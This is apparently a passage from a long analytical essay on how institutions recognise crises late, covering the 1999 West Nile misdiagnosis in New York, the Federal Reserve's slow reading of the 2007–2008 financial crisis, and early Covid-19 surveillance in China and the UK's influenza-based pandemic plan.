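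Coincidence was a reasonable guess when all anyone knew was that crows were dying, but it became less reasonable as details came in. By September 8, Tracey McNamara, the zoo's head pathologist, had found similar damage, which looked like encephalitis, in birds that died in late August and over the holiday weekend. The state's wildlife pathologist was seeing signs of it in crows. So birds and people in the same city had inflamed brains in the same weeks. The teams were not pooling their evidence, and Layton did not learn of the state pathologist's findings until September 22.

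An anomaly treated as a separate event needs its own cause and its own probability. Suppose an unexplained encephalitis kills large numbers of a city's birds in one summer out of 50. Anyone who thinks the bird deaths and the human deaths are unrelated has to accept a one-in-50 coincidence, which isn't needed if a single unknown virus is killing both.

Even so, none of the several leading experts Roehrig consulted linked the bird deaths to West Nile, because that virus was not known to kill birds either. It had killed geese and storks in Israel in 1998, but those findings were still unpublished. The bird deaths were evidence against every familiar diagnosis and best supported the conclusion that the disease was none of the known types. Officials choosing among named viruses could account for the deaths only by treating them as a separate event.

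### What ended the delay

The state health department's laboratory had doubts from the start. On September 1, two days before the announcement, it told the CDC that a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test for St. Louis encephalitis had come back negative. PCR copies a chosen stretch of a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. By about September 12, the laboratory had run many more of these tests, all negative. A single negative can mean that a sample contains too little virus, but this becomes less likely with each further negative. A later review, *Flaviviruses in Europe*, lists the negative PCR results among several reasons for doubt at the time, along with symptoms that were not typical of St. Louis encephalitis.

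From September 13 to 15, researchers on a CDC project about unexplained encephalitis met in Albany, where they heard that a federal veterinary laboratory in Ames, Iowa, had grown a virus from New York's birds and could not identify it. They suggested sending brain tissue from the human victims to Ian Lipkin, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine. State officials agreed, partly to try out his methods and partly because their own test results kept conflicting with the CDC's. The officials did not tell the Fort Collins scientists because they expected results to take weeks or months.

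Lipkin had an answer in about a week. Late on September 22 he found genetic material from a flavivirus in three patients' brains, and by September 24 he had compared it with a public database of known viruses. The closest matches were West Nile and Kunjin, an Australian virus, not St. Louis encephalitis. This method also depends on a list, and Kunjin looked like the closer match because the West Nile sequence then available came from a different branch of West Nile. But comparing sequences measures how close the best match is, so a researcher can see when nothing on the list fits well.

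Meanwhile McNamara was trying to get someone to test her birds. The Fort Collins laboratory had told her on September 9 that it was not the right one for them. One federal agency tracked wildlife and another livestock, so zoo animals fell outside the usual jurisdictions, and the state's laboratory could not test birds. She also worried about her staff, because a veterinarian had stuck himself with a needle while putting down a dying flamingo. On September 17 she contacted the Army's infectious disease institute, which agreed on September 21 to test her samples. Two days later it reported that the birds had St. Louis encephalitis or a related virus.

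By then the CDC had its own answer, so the Army's result mainly confirmed the link between birds and people. The tissue that McNamara had sent to Ames on September 9 mattered more. The Ames laboratory grew viruses from it and from the state's birds, and scientists in Fort Collins used them to identify the bird virus. The viruses reached Fort Collins on September 21, after the CDC had advised Ames to hold the shipment over a weekend.

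A report from Connecticut finally pushed the CDC to test for other viruses. The state's agricultural research station had trapped mosquitoes every summer since 1997, and after the September 3 announcement it moved traps closer to New York. On September 21 it reported finding the same virus in mosquitoes and in a dead crow, and identified it as St. Louis encephalitis. CDC staff called and learned that the station's tests could not distinguish St. Louis encephalitis from related viruses. The station had made the same mistake as the CDC, but its report was still useful. If St. Louis encephalitis was killing crows, officials no longer had a reason to treat the bird deaths and the human cases as separate, and if the virus was something else, the diagnosis itself was in doubt. The next day the CDC's bird specialist set up tests for other flaviviruses.

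On September 23, the Fort Collins laboratory retested samples from four patients. It used the same kind of antibody test as on September 3 but added West Nile and Japanese encephalitis to the American viruses on the panel. The samples reacted strongly to West Nile. The same day, the laboratory identified a "West Nile-like" virus in the birds. Experts told GAO that leaving West Nile off the first panel had been reasonable. Leaving it off was harder to justify after the repeated negative results and the reports of dead birds, since adding it took about a day.

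The CDC objected that GAO had overemphasized the moment when the animal and human investigations came together, because Lipkin and others were reaching the same conclusion from human samples. GAO replied that the animal evidence had still been critical to the timing. The chronology partly supports both agencies. Lipkin's work would have overturned the diagnosis by September 24 without the bird evidence, but the people who sent him the samples had just heard about the unidentified bird virus.

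### Why the wrong label did little harm

GAO concluded that the misdiagnosis did not significantly affect mosquito control. The main carrier of both viruses in the city was the same mosquito, *Culex pipiens*, and no antiviral drug worked against either disease, so patients' treatment did not depend on the diagnosis. The city's health commissioner was asking for help with a suspected breeding site on September 2, before the CDC had a result. The city was acting on the broader assumption that mosquitoes carried the virus, which was correct throughout. As of September 28, the CDC knew of no New Yorker who had fallen ill after control measures reached the whole city on September 11, though cooler weather probably helped too.

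Local notices began telling people to avoid daytime mosquitoes as well, because other species also carry West Nile, including *Aedes vexans*, which is active by day. When the CDC retested its samples, 18 that had been borderline or negative for St. Louis encephalitis were positive for West Nile. According to the CDC's *West Nile-Like Viral Encephalitis* (1999), such retesting was a main reason the case count rose to 50 by October 5. The final count was 62, including the seven deaths.

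McNamara and her coauthor James Wilson judged the episode much more harshly in 2020, calling it a failure of warning that cost the country a chance to prepare. Roehrig called the final identification "a formality." McNamara and Roehrig had been on opposite sides of the phone calls, and they are partly judging different things. The virus's identity hardly mattered for spraying that September, but it mattered a great deal for predicting what would come next, because West Nile multiplied so well in American crows and sparrows that it became permanently established. *A 20-year historical review of West Nile virus* (Ronca, Ruff and Murray, 2021) counts 51,702 reported American cases and 2,376 deaths from 1999 to 2019. An earlier diagnosis probably would not have stopped the spread, since more than half the birds sampled in northeast Queens had already been infected by late September, but it would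 have given other states a few more weeks' notice. Once the CDC knew what the virus was, it used dead crows to map its spread.

### The three dates

There was evidence against St. Louis encephalitis before the diagnosis was announced on September 3. Crows had been dying since early summer, and the state's first negative PCR result reached the CDC on September 1. But a recognition lag can't begin before there is a category to correct, so it starts here with the announcement. The CDC officially changed the cause of the human outbreak to a West Nile-like virus on September 27, 24 days later. If one negative test is too little to go on, the lag could instead start on September 15, when the state had a run of negative results and Ames had a bird virus it could not identify. It would then be 12 days. In either case, the last few days went to checking, because on September 24 the CDC announced West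 Nile in birds but held back the human diagnosis until it had finished sequencing.

The response lag depends on which action is measured. The spraying that began on September 3 was already suited to West Nile, so its lag is minus 24 days, counted from September 27, when the CDC changed the human diagnosis. The CDC began asking states for dead birds on September 26, a day before that change. GAO does not date the new advice about daytime mosquitoes, and in its October 8 update the CDC was still telling people to limit their time outdoors at dusk and at night.

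## The Federal Reserve and the financial crisis of 2007–2008

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, took about 14 months to replace its wrong diagnosis of the financial crisis, compared with the CDC's 24 days in New York. In August 2007, large banks suddenly became reluctant to lend to one another. The Fed treated the trouble first as a correction in the housing market, then as a contained problem with risky mortgages, then as a shortage of cash. In the summer of 2008 it worried at least as much about inflation. It first officially described a financial crisis that threatened the whole economy in October 2008, when the United States was ten months into its worst recession since the 1930s.

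Historians can follow in unusual detail how the Fed came to understand the crisis, because the Fed publishes a word-for-word transcript of each Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meeting after five years. The FOMC sets the Fed's main interest rate and meets eight times a year. The Fed's governors in Washington attend, along with the presidents of its 12 regional banks, though only five of the presidents vote at a time. The chairman in these years was Ben Bernanke, an economist known for his research on the Great Depression.

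### Mortgage securities and lending between banks

A bank that makes a home loan can keep it and collect the payments, or sell it. Before 2007, lenders sold many of their loans to investment banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors rights to the payments, called *mortgage-backed securities*. A growing share of the loans were *subprime*, made to borrowers with weak credit, and many of those started with a low "teaser" rate that later rose.

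Banks divided each pool into slices, called tranches, that took losses in a fixed order. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) describes a typical structure in which the equity tranche, about 3% of the pool, takes the first losses, the mezzanine tranche takes the next 15 to 20%, and the senior tranche, about 80%, loses nothing until the other two are gone. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million of a $100 million pool with tranches of $3 million, $17 million and $80 million, the equity tranche loses everything, the mezzanine tranche loses $7 million, or 41%, and the senior tranche loses nothing. Because of this protection, rating agencies usually gave the senior tranche their top grade, AAA.

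Bankers then bought the lower tranches of many pools, combined them, and divided the result into tranches again. This product is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and its senior tranche often got a top rating too. Suppose a CDO consists of mezzanine tranches like the one above. If a third of the pools lose 10% and the rest lose nothing, the CDO loses about 14% and its senior tranche loses nothing. But if all the pools lose 10%, the CDO loses 41% and its senior tranche loses about a quarter of its value. The top rating therefore depended on the assumption that borrowers would not default all over the country at once.

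Many holders of these securities bought them with money borrowed for days or weeks, so they had to keep finding new lenders as loans came due. Some borrowed by selling *asset-backed commercial paper*, which is short-term debt backed by the securities.

Banks also borrow from each other. The London interbank offered rate, or Libor, was an average of the rates at which large banks reported they could borrow without collateral for a set term, such as three months. An overnight index swap, or OIS, is a contract whose price shows what traders expect overnight interest rates to average over the same term. The difference between the two rates, the *Libor–OIS spread*, measures how much extra a bank charges to lend for three months instead of one day at a time. Taylor (2009) reports in *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* that the spread was steady at about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage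 points) until August 2007.

### From a housing correction to a shortage of cash

On February 7, 2007, the British bank HSBC issued the first profit warning in its 142-year history because borrowers at its American lending business were defaulting. Eisenbeis and Herring suggest in *FED Liquidity Policy during the Financial Crisis* that this may have been the first clear sign that falling house prices would hurt the financial system. In March, Bernanke told Congress that the effect of the subprime problems on the broader economy "seems likely to be contained."

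Bernanke's forecast had a sensible basis. Subprime loans were a small part of all financial assets, and Eisenbeis and Herring calculate that their fall in value was smaller than an ordinary swing in the stock market. If investors had held them in well-diversified portfolios, they could have absorbed the losses easily. But the forecast also depended on who would bear the losses, and some of the largest financial institutions held a great many of these loans and had borrowed short-term to do so.

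Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, gave the strongest warning at the June 2007 meeting, according to CNNMoney (2013). She called housing a "600-pound gorilla in the room." But she was worried that falling house prices would slow economic growth, a familiar kind of housing problem.

When the committee met on August 7, a large subprime lender had filed for bankruptcy the day before, and the investment bank Bear Stearns had just liquidated two funds that held mortgage securities. Bernanke called it an interesting question why about $100 billion of subprime losses had led to "multiple trillions of dollars of losses in paper wealth," as The New York Times reported. This was an anomaly in the sense used here, since a contained problem should not have produced losses that large. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed bet that the upset in the markets would not fundamentally change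 the real economy. The committee left its interest rate at 5.25% and wrote in that day's *FOMC statement* (2007) that "the housing correction is ongoing" and that the economy would probably keep growing moderately.

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer put a price on some of their American mortgage securities. The Libor–OIS spread jumped, and the European Central Bank lent banks €95 billion overnight. On an emergency call on August 10, Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, told colleagues that he had no sign of funding pressure at the major, more diversified institutions, according to IOL, a South African news site. The Federal Reserve stopped treating the problem as contained on August 17, eight days after BNP Paribas's announcement, when it said that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably"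 and cut the rate it charged banks that borrowed from it directly.

At the next regular meeting, in September, William Dudley, who managed the Fed's trading in the markets, answered the question that Bernanke had raised in August. According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007*, he estimated in his opening briefing that subprime losses would reach $100 billion to $200 billion. He explained that highly rated securities had done badly, so investors had lost trust in complicated securities in general and stopped buying commercial paper backed by them. Banks expected to have to take those assets back, so they held on to their cash and worried about whether other banks could repay, which raised interest rates on three-month loans. This account connected the housing market to the money market almost completely.

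David Stockton, who presented the staff's economic forecast, then told the committee that his models could not use most of this. Their treatment of how financial trouble reaches the rest of the economy was "still rudimentary," he admitted, and they left out much of what had happened. His staff adjusted the forecast by hand, using the average amount by which the models had been too optimistic in earlier periods of financial stress. The adjusted forecast was for a soft landing, with unemployment rising a few tenths of a point to nearly 5%. Stockton pointed out that this would be almost unprecedented. Unemployment was above 7% by the end of 2008.

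That forecast relied heavily on comparison with past crises. Stockton began by reading out the staff's gloomy forecast from September 1998, when the near-failure of a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management had frightened the markets, and then the cheerful one from six months later. Governor Randall Kroszner compared 1998 with the current episode in detail but thought the current challenge was much greater, because the uncertainty came from "a change in the whole model" of how the markets worked. Governor Frederic Mishkin placed this crisis between those the Fed had settled quickly, such as 1998, and the early 1990s, when banks needed years to repair their finances. He warned of a downward spiral in which financial trouble and a weak economy would make each other worse. Bernanke also worried about a spiral, mainly between housing and jobs, and mentioned "the financial crisis" in passing.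 The committee cut its rate by half a point.

Opinions diverged further that autumn. Geithner said at one meeting that "the panic has receded," according to the Inquirer's *Transcripts show Fed underestimated crisis in 2007*. By December, Yellen had given up hope that the turmoil would fade without serious damage, and Calculated Risk (2013) reported that she was pushing for an aggressive response. In Marketplace's *Fed transcripts from 2007 show divided board* (2013), the economist Justin Wolfers called the split startling because everyone at the table had the same data.

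### Liquidity or solvency

A bank has a *liquidity* problem if it owns enough to cover its debts but cannot raise cash quickly. It has a *solvency* problem if its debts exceed what it owns. Central bank loans can fix a liquidity problem but not a solvency problem, which requires new capital or an orderly closure.

From August 2007 the Fed treated the crisis as a liquidity problem. In December it created the Term Auction Facility, which auctioned short-term loans to banks against many kinds of collateral. According to the Federal Reserve's *94th Annual Report, 2007*, the facility was for "sound banks."

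The main evidence for a shortage of cash was the Libor–OIS spread, but a solvency problem would also have widened it. A bank charges more for a three-month loan if it expects to need the money itself or if it fears that the borrower will fail. New York's first antibody test was ambiguous in the same way, since it came up positive for either of two viruses. At the September meeting, Dudley said that three-month loans had also become so expensive that anyone who asked for one looked desperate, so lenders learned something about a bank's solvency from its need for cash.

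To tell the two explanations apart, John Taylor and the San Francisco Fed economist John Williams compared the rates on loans between banks with and without collateral. A bank that only wants to keep its cash should be reluctant to make either kind of loan, but a bank that fears default should still lend against collateral. The gap between the rates is therefore a sign of *counterparty risk*, the danger that the other side won't pay. They found that this gap explained much of the movement in the Libor–OIS spread and that the auctions had no clear effect on the spread. Taylor compares the bad securities to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, because nobody wanted to be left with them and nobody knew who had them. On this view, the Fed should have pushed banks to disclose their losses and raise capital.

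James McAndrews, Asani Sarkar and Zhenyu Wang disputed the result in a 2008 New York Fed staff report. They objected that Taylor and Williams had tested whether the spread was lower on auction days than on other days, a test that would miss a lasting reduction because the spread would also be lower on the days that followed. They instead measured how much the spread changed around auctions and announcements, and concluded that the facility had reduced it by more than half a percentage point in total.

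The objection to the test is sound, but it does not settle the diagnosis, because the loans could have eased the strain while doubts about solvency remained. The length of the crisis is better evidence. Eisenbeis and Herring argue that true liquidity crises do not last for months, so a central bank still lending after several months should start asking whether the borrowers are solvent. In August 2008 the Fed had $150 billion in auction loans outstanding, and traders still expected the spread to stay around 50 basis points, five times its normal level, for another year or two.

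Officials also had reasons not to raise the question. Eisenbeis and Herring point out that supervisors often lack reliable figures on a bank's solvency, and that lending lets them postpone a painful decision about closing it. A more respectable reason was the fear of causing a panic. In March 2008, as Bear Stearns was collapsing, Geithner told colleagues that nothing was more dangerous than feeding doubts about the basic strength of the financial system. A health department can announce a new virus without making anyone sick, but a central bank that publicly wonders whether banks are insolvent may set off a run on them. That risk is a good reason for caution in public, but a weaker one in a private meeting whose transcript stays secret for five years.

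### Inflation, then collapse

By the summer of 2008, the Fed had cut its target interest rate to 2%, helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns and begun lending directly to investment banks. Oil prices were at record highs, and in June most participants in the Fed's rate-setting committee thought inflation was more likely to exceed their forecasts than to fall short of them.

Dudley's briefing on August 5 was mostly about the troubles of financial firms. According to the Federal Reserve's transcript, he called the news from the financial sector "quite bleak in most respects" and described how the investment bank Merrill Lynch had sold CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion for $6.7 billion. Merrill had lent the buyer three-quarters of the price, so it received about 6 cents in cash for each dollar of face value. Five weeks earlier it had valued the same CDOs at $11.1 billion. A company in need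 of cash might sell at a discount, but a price that low also suggested that other firms were overvaluing similar assets. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked what "normal" would look like after losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The committee held its rate at 2% and announced that inflation was a "significant concern." Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed voted to raise the rate.

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15. When the committee met the next day, the insurance company AIG was also close to failing. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, argued for a rate cut. He said that the week was already historic and that the labor market was weakening, BuzzFeed reported. Others feared that a cut would be an over-reaction, according to The Irish Times, and some thought the crisis would pass fairly quickly. The committee voted unanimously to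 leave the rate at 2%, and the Fed said that strains in the markets had "increased significantly" and that "inflation has been high." That evening, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In the same week, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds.

On October 8, the Fed and five other central banks cut their rates together. In a joint statement, they said the "intensification of the financial crisis" had increased the danger to growth and reduced the danger of inflation. At the meeting on October 28–29, Yellen told the committee that it was "becoming abundantly clear that we are in the midst of a serious global meltdown," according to the Daily Herald's *Transcripts show Fed grappling with 2008 crisis* (2014). The Federal Reserve's transcript shows that every participant had cut their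 forecast for growth in the second half of the year by at least two percentage points since June. Almost none still thought inflation was likely to be higher than expected.

The crisis was still hard to forecast after the Fed recognized what kind it was. Most participants expected unemployment to peak at 7 to 7.5% in 2009, but it reached 10%. Stockton told them he had "no idea" when or how the shock would fade.

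### Why the committee was slow

In *Seeing Like the Fed*, the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) argue that the Federal Reserve's policy committee was slow to recognize the crisis because it interpreted events through macroeconomics, the study of totals such as output, inflation and unemployment. They analyzed transcripts of 72 meetings from 2000 to 2008 with a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text is about each group. They set the number of groups at 15. Macroeconomic topics dominated the meetings throughout, while issues involved in the crisis, such as housing and the financial products built on mortgages, remained separate topics. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they conclude that the committee never connected these issues,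 and that its members hardly recognized an economic meltdown was under way even after Lehman failed.

They attribute this partly to training. Most participants had learned to think about the economy through macroeconomic theory, in which banks and securities played a small part. The meetings were also organized by region. Each president reported on conditions in his or her district, such as how builders and retailers were doing. A mortgage in Florida could end up in a CDO that a bank in Germany financed with commercial paper sold in New York, and no district's report would have included the whole chain.

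The topic model is weaker evidence for this than it appears. People use different words to discuss houses and derivatives, so a program that groups words by how they occur together will tend to separate the two subjects even if speakers understand how they are related. The argument therefore depends on the researchers' close reading of the transcripts. The September 2007 meeting is a problem for it, because Dudley, Kroszner and Mishkin all connected mortgages to securities and to lending by banks. But Stockton's admission supports a narrower version of the argument, that the committee heard about these connections and then made its forecast with models that left them out.

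Golub and colleagues read many of the same meetings and conclude that officials knew about the dangers but were not very worried. In the transcripts from 2003 to 2007, they found that inflation-related terms usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, while "subprime" and the names of the new financial products were rare until 2007. The committee did discuss housing at length in June 2005, when one staff economist warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. The Atlanta Fed's president passed on his bank supervisors' view that the market in parts of Florida was "an accident waiting to happen." Another staff member described how a burst bubble could lead to a credit crunch. John Williams, who would later study the Libor–OIS spread with Taylor, answered him with simulations from the Fed's main model of the economy.

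Golub and colleagues found no evidence that financial firms had captured the Fed. They attribute the Fed's calm to three shared assumptions: that it should use interest rates to control inflation rather than to deflate bubbles, that investors' self-interest generally kept risk in check, and that the Fed could deal with a bubble after it burst. The third assumption had recent support, because the Fed had cut rates after technology stocks collapsed in 2000 and the recession was mild. Routine reinforced all three, since Fed meetings followed a set agenda that had no natural place for a warning about mortgage lending. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, only 12 of the 14,253 documents that the Fed published between 1998 and 2008 mention Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998. Officials in 2007 remembered that episode mainly as a shock that had done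 the economy little harm.

Golub's explanation fits 2005 and 2006 better, because officials who expect to clean up after a collapse have little reason to trace how it would spread. The limits of the frame and the models explain more about the period after August 2007, when the cleanup had started but was not working.

In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the economist Bradford DeLong names Dudley, Yellen, Rosengren, Mishkin and Governor Donald Kohn as the participants who understood events in 2008 better than the rest. Dudley dealt with traders every day, and Rosengren had studied how the collapse of Japan's banks in the 1990s cut lending in the United States. Both knew a kind of crisis that the forecasting models left out. Even so, Dudley had told the committee in August 2007 that the troubles at Bear Stearns posed no great risk to the economy.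 DeLong also chose the five in hindsight, when some participants would look wiser than others even by chance.

Of these officials, only Mishkin and Kohn had a vote in August 2008, and Mishkin left after that meeting. Dudley was on the staff, and it was not Yellen's or Rosengren's turn to vote. DeLong wonders whether Bernanke would have acted sooner if he had heard each side in private and then decided, as earlier chairmen did, instead of building a consensus in the meeting.

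On his blog New Monetarism (2014), the economist Stephen Williamson doubts that the committee's debates mattered so much. He argues that the New York Fed and the governors in Washington made the big decisions about lending and rescues, and that the interest rate had little effect on the crisis for most of 2008. If he is right, the transcripts exaggerate the delay, because they record the thinking of a group that did not control the response. But Bernanke and Geithner led both the committee and the rescues, and in the spring of 2008 they were still describing the crisis mainly as a problem of liquidity.

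### An old panic in a new place

Gary Gorton, an economist at Yale, argues that the crisis was a bank run like those the United States repeatedly suffered in the 19th century. In a classic run, depositors who can't tell which banks are sound withdraw their money from all of them. Since the 1930s, government insurance has largely prevented such runs by ordinary depositors. In 2007 the nervous lenders were companies and investment funds lending through markets that the insurance did not cover.

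One such market was for repurchase agreements, or *repos*, short-term loans secured by securities. A nervous lender can ask for more collateral for each dollar it lends. If it has been lending $100 against $100 of securities and now offers only $90, the borrower must find another $10 or sell something. The gap between the value of the securities and the loan is called a *haircut*. When many lenders raise their haircuts together, borrowers have to sell at the same time, prices fall, and lenders become more nervous. The public does not see this happening because nobody lines up outside a bank. Dudley had reported rising haircuts in September 2007.

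The crisis was therefore a familiar kind of run, but much of it was on investment banks and funds. Central banks had known for more than a century how to respond to a run. Eisenbeis and Herring give the traditional rules: lend freely, against good collateral, to solvent institutions, at a high rate. The Fed could not simply apply them because its ordinary lending served commercial banks, so it had to create new programs. Comparing the crisis only with 1998 or 2001 would have missed its similarity to 1907. Fridson (2017), reviewing Gorton's *Misunderstanding Financial Crises*, notes Gorton's complaint that mathematics has crowded history out of economics.

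An institution can thus be right about the general kind of crisis and wrong about the specifics. In 1999, New York officials identified the wrong virus but were right that mosquitoes carried it, which was enough to know what to spray. In 2007, the Fed was similarly right that lenders were withdrawing their money, and its loans helped. But to decide which borrowers should get those loans, the Fed also needed to know which of them were insolvent, and it did not.

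### When the recession officially began

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organization, decides when recessions begin and end. On December 1, 2008, it announced that the economy had peaked in December 2007. This official dating came about a year after the peak, when Lehman had already failed and the central banks had cut rates together. In late October, Yellen was still describing a recession as a forecast.

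This delay is partly deliberate. The committee waits until it is unlikely to have to revise its decision, and early figures can mislead, as when output grew in the second quarter of 2008 during what turned out to be a recession. The committee's delay also does less harm than the Fed's, because no agency needs the announcement to act. But the announcement comes too late to help anyone choose a response, and anyone measuring how quickly officials recognized the recession has to use their forecasts instead.

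### Measuring the delay

The first strong evidence that the problem was not contained came on August 9, 2007, when BNP Paribas closed its funds and banks became wary of lending to each other. The Fed dropped its first classification of the problem only eight days later. But its next classification was also wrong, or at least incomplete, and the Fed did not officially describe a crisis of the whole financial system until October 8, 2008, a recognition lag of 14 months. If August 2007 seems too early a starting point, the lag is just under seven months when measured from mid-March 2008, when a major investment bank collapsed despite seven months of emergency lending.

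The response lag varies with the action. For lending, the lag is negative because the Fed began its emergency lending more than a year before it reclassified the crisis. A solvency problem called for giving banks new capital, which the Fed had no power to do. Congress gave the Treasury the money on October 3, 2008, and the Treasury announced on October 14 that it would invest in banks, six days after the central banks' joint statement. The Fed's interest rate reached nearly zero on December 16, about ten weeks after the statement.

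In the week after Lehman's failure, according to American Banker, Bernanke told the committee that the ideal would be to have a well-developed structure in place before a crisis begins. The Fed had something close to one by March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic hit the markets. It cut its rate on March 3 and took it almost to zero 12 days later. In 2007–2008, it had taken 15 months to get from the first cut to the same point. Between March 17 and 23, the Fed announced four lending programs that revived or closely copied ones from 2008, for commercial paper, investment banks, money market funds and securities backed by loans. It had taken more than eight months to introduce the originals.

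The comparison somewhat overstates how much better the Fed did in 2020. Its interest rate was already below 2%, so it had less to cut, and the cause of the downturn was obvious, so nobody had to work out which banks held bad mortgages. Part of the 2020 crisis was new, though, because investors sold even US government bonds, which they normally buy when they are frightened. The Fed bought more than $1 trillion of these bonds within about five weeks. It had learned to buy bonds on a large scale in the earlier crisis, so it could act without first deciding what kind of problem this was. The National Bureau of Economic Research was also faster, announcing on June 8, 2020, that the economy had peaked in February.

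## Covid-19: a new virus handled with old assumptions

Covid-19 is an infectious disease that spread around the world from Wuhan, China, starting in late 2019. By March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted more than 7 million deaths, and the true number is probably much higher. The cause is SARS-CoV-2, a coronavirus related to the one that caused the 2002–2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).

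Scientists and health officials had to work out what the virus was, what sort of epidemic to expect and how it spread between people. They corrected some of their first answers much faster than others. Chinese scientists recognized the virus as new within weeks. The British government first followed a plan for influenza and abandoned it after about two months. The WHO announced that the virus was not airborne and took more than a year to change its position.

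### Identifying the virus

The first patients whom the Wuhan authorities formally reported fell ill between about December 1 and December 8, 2019, according to *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*. On December 31 the city's health commission announced a cluster of viral pneumonia it could not explain, and China notified the WHO. On January 9, 2020, Chinese authorities announced they had found a new coronavirus. Two days later a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published its genome, so laboratories anywhere could design a test without a sample of the virus.

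The Wuhan commission had classified the cluster as "none of the known types" on the day of its announcement. Unlike the CDC in New York, it never had to withdraw a mistaken diagnosis.

Chinese officials were slower to work out how people were catching the virus. They suspected a large seafood market that also sold live wild animals, disinfected it on December 30 and closed it on January 1. According to *COVID-19 in Wuhan, China*, 27 of the first 41 patients with a confirmed infection had been there. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* reports that by January 5, officials were monitoring more than 160 close contacts of patients, none of whom had an infection. Both facts suggested that people caught the virus at the market and rarely from each other. But the first two known patients in Wuhan had not visited the market, and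 investigators had found one family whose members fell ill together. China's National Health Commission confirmed on January 20 that the virus spread between people. Over the previous ten days, the number of cases had grown from about 100 to about 400 while millions of people traveled for the Chinese New Year.

### China's alarm for unexplained pneumonia

In 2004, after SARS, China had built a surveillance system for such a situation. Hospitals and clinics must report any patient with pneumonia of unknown cause who has a fever, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray and a normal or low white blood cell count, and who has not improved after three to five days of antibiotics. A low count and a failure of antibiotics both suggest a virus rather than bacteria. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* notes that doctors may decide for themselves how much testing to do before calling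 a cause unknown.

Researchers from the Chinese and American CDCs tested the system three years before the pandemic. In *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019) report that trained officers read the records of two hospitals in Anhui province every day from late February to late May 2016. Of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the definition, and the hospitals reported none of them to the national system. In 76% of the interviews about these cases, the doctor did not know that the system existed. None of the 37 doctors interviewed at one hospital had heard of it, compared with 55% at the other, which specialized in infectious diseases. The government had not run national training since 2008, so younger doctors knew the least about it.

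A report also had to pass through several people. A doctor told a supervisor, who told a director, who decided whether to consult a committee of experts. The committee then decided whether to enter the case in the national system. For one patient in the study, who had severe lung failure, the committee agreed that the case met the definition, and the local CDC tested for influenza. When the test came back negative, the committee did not report the case. This was a mistake, because ruling out influenza made the pneumonia harder to explain, and the system existed to find unexplained pneumonia.

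In practice the system mainly detected bird flu. Laboratories tested samples for bird flu, and tested for SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a related coronavirus disease, only if the patient belonged to a cluster or had traveled to certain places. The system had found several new influenza viruses in people this way.

Reporting every case would not have worked either. Xiang and colleagues estimate that if all of China's 20,000 hospitals followed the rules, they would report hundreds of thousands of patients a year. During an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, officials let doctors report directly, without going through the committee. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years, and laboratories were soon overstretched. Officials then restored the old procedure.

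The definition fits so many ordinary patients that meeting it is only weak evidence of a new virus. About 13% of the respiratory patients in the study met it. Even if every patient with a new virus also met it, the likelihood ratio could not exceed about eight. If one in a million respiratory patients has a new virus, meeting the definition raises the chance to at most about eight in a million.

A cluster of similar patients is much stronger evidence, but doctors rarely wrote down the facts that would reveal one. In the study, contact with another person with a respiratory illness appeared in the medical records of 5% of the patients who met the definition. When officers asked the patients directly, 19% reported such contact.

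China's CDC detected 44 patients with unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan between December 31 and January 3. An expert mission for the WHO later identified 174 cases in Hubei, the surrounding province, that dated from December, according to *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*. Surveillance had caught roughly a quarter of them by January 3. The comparison is a little unfair, because the mission knew which virus it was looking for and some of the 174 may never have met the definition of unexplained pneumonia. Still, the 44 patients were detected on or after the day of the public announcement, which suggests that the system did more to count the cluster than to discover it.

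### A plan for influenza

In 2019 many experts thought the United Kingdom was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic."

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, two years after a swine flu outbreak. It was written for influenza, but officials believed they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, and some summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything." Their 2019 list of worst cases included an influenza pandemic in which 32.8 million people fell ill and 820,000 died. It also included a new infectious disease, modeled on SARS, in which 2,000 people fell ill and 200 died, because simple contact tracing would stop it. Officials had no scenario for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, as Covid-19 did.

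The influenza strategy left out most of what governments ended up doing in 2020. It said that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it planned for the consequences. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die, and prepared for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. It said it was uncertain whether measures to slow the spread would work and did not mention *suppression*, which means restricting contact so severely that the number of infections falls. The plan was to encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life and to rely on voluntary cooperation. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic.

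Britain knew how to test patients, trace their contacts and isolate them, but it did this in a separate program for rare and dangerous infections. Nobody had planned to do it for a whole population. From 2008 to 2019, official risk assessments referred to a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

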